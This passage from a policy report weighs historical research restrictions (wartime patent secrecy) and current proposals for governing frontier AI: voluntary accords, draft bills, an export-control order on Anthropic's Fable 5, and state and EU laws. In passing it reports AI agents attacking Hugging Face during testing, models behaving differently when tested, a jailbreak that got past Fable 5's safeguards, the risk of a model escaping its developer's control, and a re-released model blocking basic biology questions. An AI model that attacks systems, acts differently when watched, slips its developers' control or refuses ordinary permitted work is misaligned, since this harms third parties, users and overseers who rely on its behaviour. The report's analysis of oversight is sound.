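Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a much broader restriction. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one patent application in 25. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and other technologies, many with commercial uses. Inventors could not appeal an order, and those who disobeyed one could spend up to two years in prison.

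Officials rarely lifted an order early. In one agency's records of 4,837 orders, Gross found only 311 marked as cancelled. A memo from the time described a "natural tendency" to play it safe. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross used the programme's sudden end to estimate its effects. An invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He compared early and late secret patents with ordinary patents of the same type and year, and counted how often later patents cited each group. This was better than simply comparing secret and ordinary patents, because officials tended to choose more important inventions for secrecy.

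Secret patents filed in 1945 by inventors without government research contracts were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Gross found no such difference among government contractors, who could ask permission to disclose secret inventions, especially to military suppliers. He thinks long secrecy produced a "missing generation" of follow-on inventions. The difference was greatest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that other inventors eventually used the hidden work.

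Firms that received more secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms without government contracts were affected most. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. New chemical terms from secret patents hardly ever appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they appeared as often as terms from other patents.

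The wartime secrecy orders on patents seem to have worked. New terms from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. This shows that the public learned little about the inventions while the orders were in force, but not whether enemy spies learned more. Other wartime security measures may also have helped keep them secret.

Patent data has other limits. A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross could not count follow-on inventions from before then. His records identify about three-quarters of the secrecy orders, and the missing orders, if they make any difference, probably make the effects look smaller than they were. The Du Pont evidence comes from only one company. Still, Gross compared inventions that were secret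 for different lengths of time, so his study is stronger evidence that restriction itself caused the loss than the anthrax study is.

The US patent office still issues secrecy orders, but far fewer than it used to. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 for 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. A 1951 law limits each order to a year unless an agency asks to renew it, and lets inventors appeal.

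### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI research is more general than any of these fields. A ban on altering bird flu affects a few laboratories, while a ban on making general models more capable would affect medicine, software and most other sciences. The losses could be much larger than the ones Casman and Gross measured. A ban could also prevent more harm, since the same models may help with many kinds of attack. Where developers can separate a hazardous ability from the rest, as with software that designs viruses, restricting only that ability should cause far smaller losses.

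AI is also much easier to copy than a pathogen. Select-agent rules can rely on locked laboratories because someone has to grow and transport anthrax. An AI method is more like an encryption algorithm, and the US experience with cryptography suggests that controls on published methods will mostly burden people who obey them. AI companies may be able to keep some unpublished methods secret for a while, since thousands of American inventions stayed largely out of public view for several years during the war. But companies can't impose wartime penalties, and their researchers often move to competitors.

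Much frontier AI research is privately funded. The US government could pause gain-of-function experiments by withholding grants, but withholding AI research grants would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic. It would mainly restrict academic researchers, who do much of the outside testing of the companies' models. Limiting frontier research effectively would require laws that cover private companies.

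Restrictions tend to last longer than planned, as the 60-day pause on flu research did, and officials have little reason to lift them. Restrictions on AI should therefore expire unless someone can justify renewing them. Wartime officials could cancel a secrecy order if the enemy already had similar technology. The same test would be useful in AI, where open-weight models often match restricted ones within months.

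Governments can also reduce the harm that restrictions cause. Anthrax research became less efficient under restrictions, but more government funding kept it from shrinking. Patent secrecy hurt small firms most, and small AI developers would probably have the most trouble with complicated safety rules. Helping them comply could protect them, and clear exemptions for harmless work could prevent delays like those tuberculosis researchers have faced.

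The cryptography controls and the patent orders dealt with technologies that could not cause harm by themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before anyone had published or released the model. Restricting publication would not have prevented the attack, and secrecy might make it harder for outsiders to discover similar failures. Asilomar is a better precedent because its safeguards applied to the experiments themselves. AI companies can likewise isolate their models and limit what the models can do, at least until researchers understand the danger.

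Biologists could relax their rules on recombinant DNA as experiments showed that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Unlike bacteria, some AI models behave differently because they are being tested. Reassuring results from early tests are therefore weaker grounds for relaxing controls on AI than they were for recombinant DNA.

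## Who should set the controls and enforce them

Someone has to decide when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what evidence would justify relaxing the rules. AI companies could each decide for themselves, agree on common standards, or obey laws that governments write and enforce. These arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and what happens to those that break them.

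| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company | The company, and any outsiders it invites | Criticism, unless the company changes the policy first |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | AI companies together | Not stated | Not stated |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and the White House | An auditor that each company picks | Possibly action by a consumer protection agency |
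| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Congress | Evaluators registered with the government | In extreme cases, a court order halting the model |

By default, companies set their own controls. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that Anthropic alone decided in April not to release Mythos Preview widely. No regulator could have required this, and the article adds that no government could have stopped a wide release. That last claim looked doubtful two months later, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

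### Agreements among companies

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, applied the company's idea of shared capability thresholds to superintelligence. They proposed that AI companies agree on how far it may exceed human abilities, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal is a statement of intent until someone settles these points.

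The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is more specific about how to check companies. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists its four commitments. Each company must set up internal controls to monitor its models, give a team the power to run those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

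The Accord is voluntary, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that broke its public promise. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it could act against a company that lied about its controls, but probably not against one that honestly described weak ones. It usually responds to a first offense by ordering the company to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys. The Cato Institute also complains that the Accord doesn't specify when the government may intervene or with what powers.

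### Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei has called for legislation, and Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind the bill would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review the companies regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

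The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

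None of the duties Baker Botts lists would slow training, so the draft is much milder than the law Amodei has outlined, which would include waiting periods between models. The draft also seems designed to prevent a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A trusted partner soon told the government that someone could get round the safeguards. The partner was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

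On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department imposed it by private letter. Anthropic needed US permission before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when nothing leaves the country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

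Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality to comply with the order by blocking only some users, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. The company instead shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was running an automated test of Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

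The US government cited national security in its directive to suspend access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic described the weakness in the model's safeguards as narrow and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It thought no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

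On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that sent more cybersecurity requests to an older model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In a letter seen by Bloomberg, he added that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Although no statute required companies to get AI models approved, the export restriction had become a form of licensing.

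Customers could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some found it worse than before, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

The order shows that the US government can stop an American company's model in an afternoon. But the government had no published standard for how well safeguards must work, no duty to give written evidence, no deadline for a decision, and no independent person to hear Anthropic's side. It also had no way to restrict only the model's dangerous abilities. The officials may have been right to worry, since Anthropic did find safeguards to add. Outsiders can't tell, because neither side published enough to show how serious the weakness was.

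Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* suggests that the government used the only tool it had. Some people wondered whether officials held a grudge against Anthropic, because the company was already suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. That suspicion eased when the government also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

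### Laws in force in December 2026

Several laws apply to frontier models, but they ask for different things at different stages.

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Training | EU: notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. California: publish a safety framework, including how the company protects unreleased weights. |
| Internal use | California: send the state regular summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. |
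| Release | EU: document the model, and assess and reduce its most serious risks. California: publish a report on each new frontier model. |
| After release | EU: report serious incidents without undue delay. California: report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York, from January 2027: report within 72 hours. |
| Every year | Illinois, from 2028: an independent audit of compliance. |

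The EU's powers are the strongest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the EU's AI Act mostly does not cover a model that a company develops for its own use and never puts on the market, so the company could use it to build its successors with little European oversight.

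California's law covers some internal use, but it relies on companies to assess their own risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The full duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The law's definition of a critical incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophe, so it is unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would count.

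In *United States*, Tam describes the New York and Illinois laws and a narrower Connecticut law that focuses on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks. None of these state laws requires a company to get permission before training a model.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in early June, set up government testing of frontier models before release. The testing is officially voluntary. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it amounts to compulsory licensing, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knows what a company must do to pass. A voluntary scheme is hard to refuse if the government can follow up with an export order.

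The government later wrote a framework for the testing but kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects safety because the UK AI Security Institute depends on early access to American models.

### Rules that outsiders can check

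The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the law can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Whether compliance can be checked in these ways is a good test for any proposed rule. A duty to "develop AI responsibly" fails because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company had complied.

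A required waiting period between models could be enforced. The law would measure the wait from when the company saved the finished model to when it first used that model in research on a successor. The company's computers would record both times, the company would report them, and an auditor with access to the records could check the report against them. The auditor would also need to look for mislabelled research, such as capability work that staff had called safety testing. A limit on capability would be harder to enforce until companies had a common way to measure it.

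*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that large developers file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated AI research and how people are overseeing it. Developers would also report any important change within four business days, and auditors would have to be able to check the figures. Such reports would give officials the information they lacked in June, though someone would still need the authority to act on it.

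### Capture by large firms

Rules can protect established companies if new ones can't afford to comply, as Le Pogam fears. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers themselves rather than particular models or uses. They point out that a model's danger increasingly depends on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, and that technical thresholds for models soon go out of date. Insurance and financial law already regulate companies this way.

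Applying the rules only to large companies spares start-ups, but a small company that bought or copied a dangerous model might escape them. Better algorithms will also let smaller companies train such models themselves. A short list of basic duties for anyone with a sufficiently dangerous model would narrow this gap, although regulators would then have to decide which models are dangerous enough.

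Large firms may also gain by helping to write the rules. Anthropic drafted its own bill, and OpenAI published a federal blueprint the day after Trump's order. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Altman and Musk's praise for the idea is a reason for caution, because the body would oversee their companies.

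FINRA at least has a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, overseeing it. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is the most likely candidate for that role in AI, but it would need far more expertise. Ball writes that officials fired its new head within days of hiring him, and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. That could take years, and in the meantime, giving CAISI more staff and secure funding seems the quickest way to make the government less dependent on the companies for technical advice.

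### Unchecked officials

A government that has the power to stop dangerous models can also use it against companies whose politics or products it dislikes. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes a licensing agency like the one for medicines. He thinks the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one agency, and that licensing would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. He would rather have private organisations verify companies' safety claims.

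The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* suggests two protections against abuse: a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, like the one in Anthropic's draft, and a requirement that the government defend any shutdown before a judge. It notes that these could slow the response to a real emergency. The delay need not be long, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so and hear the full argument later.

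The threshold is a bigger problem, because the Hugging Face attack did far less than $1 billion in damage and hurt nobody. To stop the agents' training afterwards, the government would have had to convince a judge that a much worse attack was foreseeable in the near future. A law could instead allow milder orders on weaker evidence. For example, an official might be able to require better isolation or a two-week delay after a serious incident, but need a judge's approval to order a model withdrawn.

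The US Constitution also limits what officials can do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind models but not their weights. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban imposed before publication, which American courts rarely allow. Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, which depends on restricting research, so he had no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles. Controls on weights and training seem much safer legally than controls on papers.

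### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. Good motives may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Companies can avoid the problem by acting separately. Anthropic and OpenAI may each delay training, as long as they don't agree to do so. But this gives up most of the benefit of an agreement, which is that each company knows its rivals will slow down too.

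A law requiring everyone to slow down would solve the antitrust problem, as would an exemption from Congress. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) points out that state governments can also let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that limited raisin sales, because the state itself had imposed the restraint. Later decisions added that a state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies.

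California could therefore authorise a joint testing standard, or perhaps even a limited pause, but its officials would have to review the terms and be able to reject them. This supervision would also help prevent companies from using a safety agreement to divide up the market. State approval would not protect the companies from European competition authorities.

### Federal override of state law

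Congress can override (preempt) state laws. Arnold and Amdur want Congress rather than the states to control AI because AI is central to national security and foreign relations (*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, 2026). Rubenstein thinks that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and perhaps a moral duty to protect people (*The Myth of Inevitability*, 2026).

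These views conflict less than they seem, since Rubenstein's argument depends on Congress failing to act. The danger is a federal law that removes state rules and puts little in their place. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's June plan would override state laws on the same safety risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could recommend only changes, not block a release. Under such a law, Illinois might lose its annual audits before they began, and no federal agency would gain the power to stop a dangerous model.

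Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill. It would then set a national minimum that states could exceed. Companies might reasonably object to following many different rules, but the burden is still modest because California and New York have similar requirements. If Congress wants a single national standard instead, it could leave state laws in force until the federal regulator has begun its work.

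### Audits without consequences

An audit achieves little if the company can ignore its findings, and under the Accord no finding automatically forces a company to stop. The Cato Institute argues that audits still help, because after an accident they would let courts tell recklessness from an honest mistake. A company that had ignored its auditor's warning would find it much harder to defend itself against a claim for damages.

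An audit can lead to liability, but liability has limits. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that shareholders can lose only what they invested, and that no payment can make up for an existential disaster. It calls for licensing, independent evaluation, liability and financial backstops to be in place before AI companies sell shares to the public. It also reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of its commitments to pay for computing. A company in that position has a strong incentive to keep going despite a worrying audit.

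Liability works better for moderate harms, such as a cyberattack on an identifiable company, than for catastrophes. For the worst dangers, the law would have to set the consequences of an audit's findings in advance. For instance, if an auditor found that a company couldn't monitor its AI agents, the company might have to stop training them until the auditor confirmed that the problem was fixed.

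### Prospects in the new Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI bill would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, 31 Republican representatives.

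Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because some Republican senators already want action and ordinary voters in both parties feel much the same about AI. But he guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority for strong rules. The Cato Institute welcomes the threat of a veto as a barrier to heavy regulation.

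Narrower measures have better prospects. Wiblin sees signs that very large majorities support whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports, and he suggests funding CAISI through a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Trahan's revised bill would also require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

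Congress can also investigate without the president's signature. Wiblin wants company staff to say under oath how much computing power they are using to train new models and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. In the meantime, he wants California to act.
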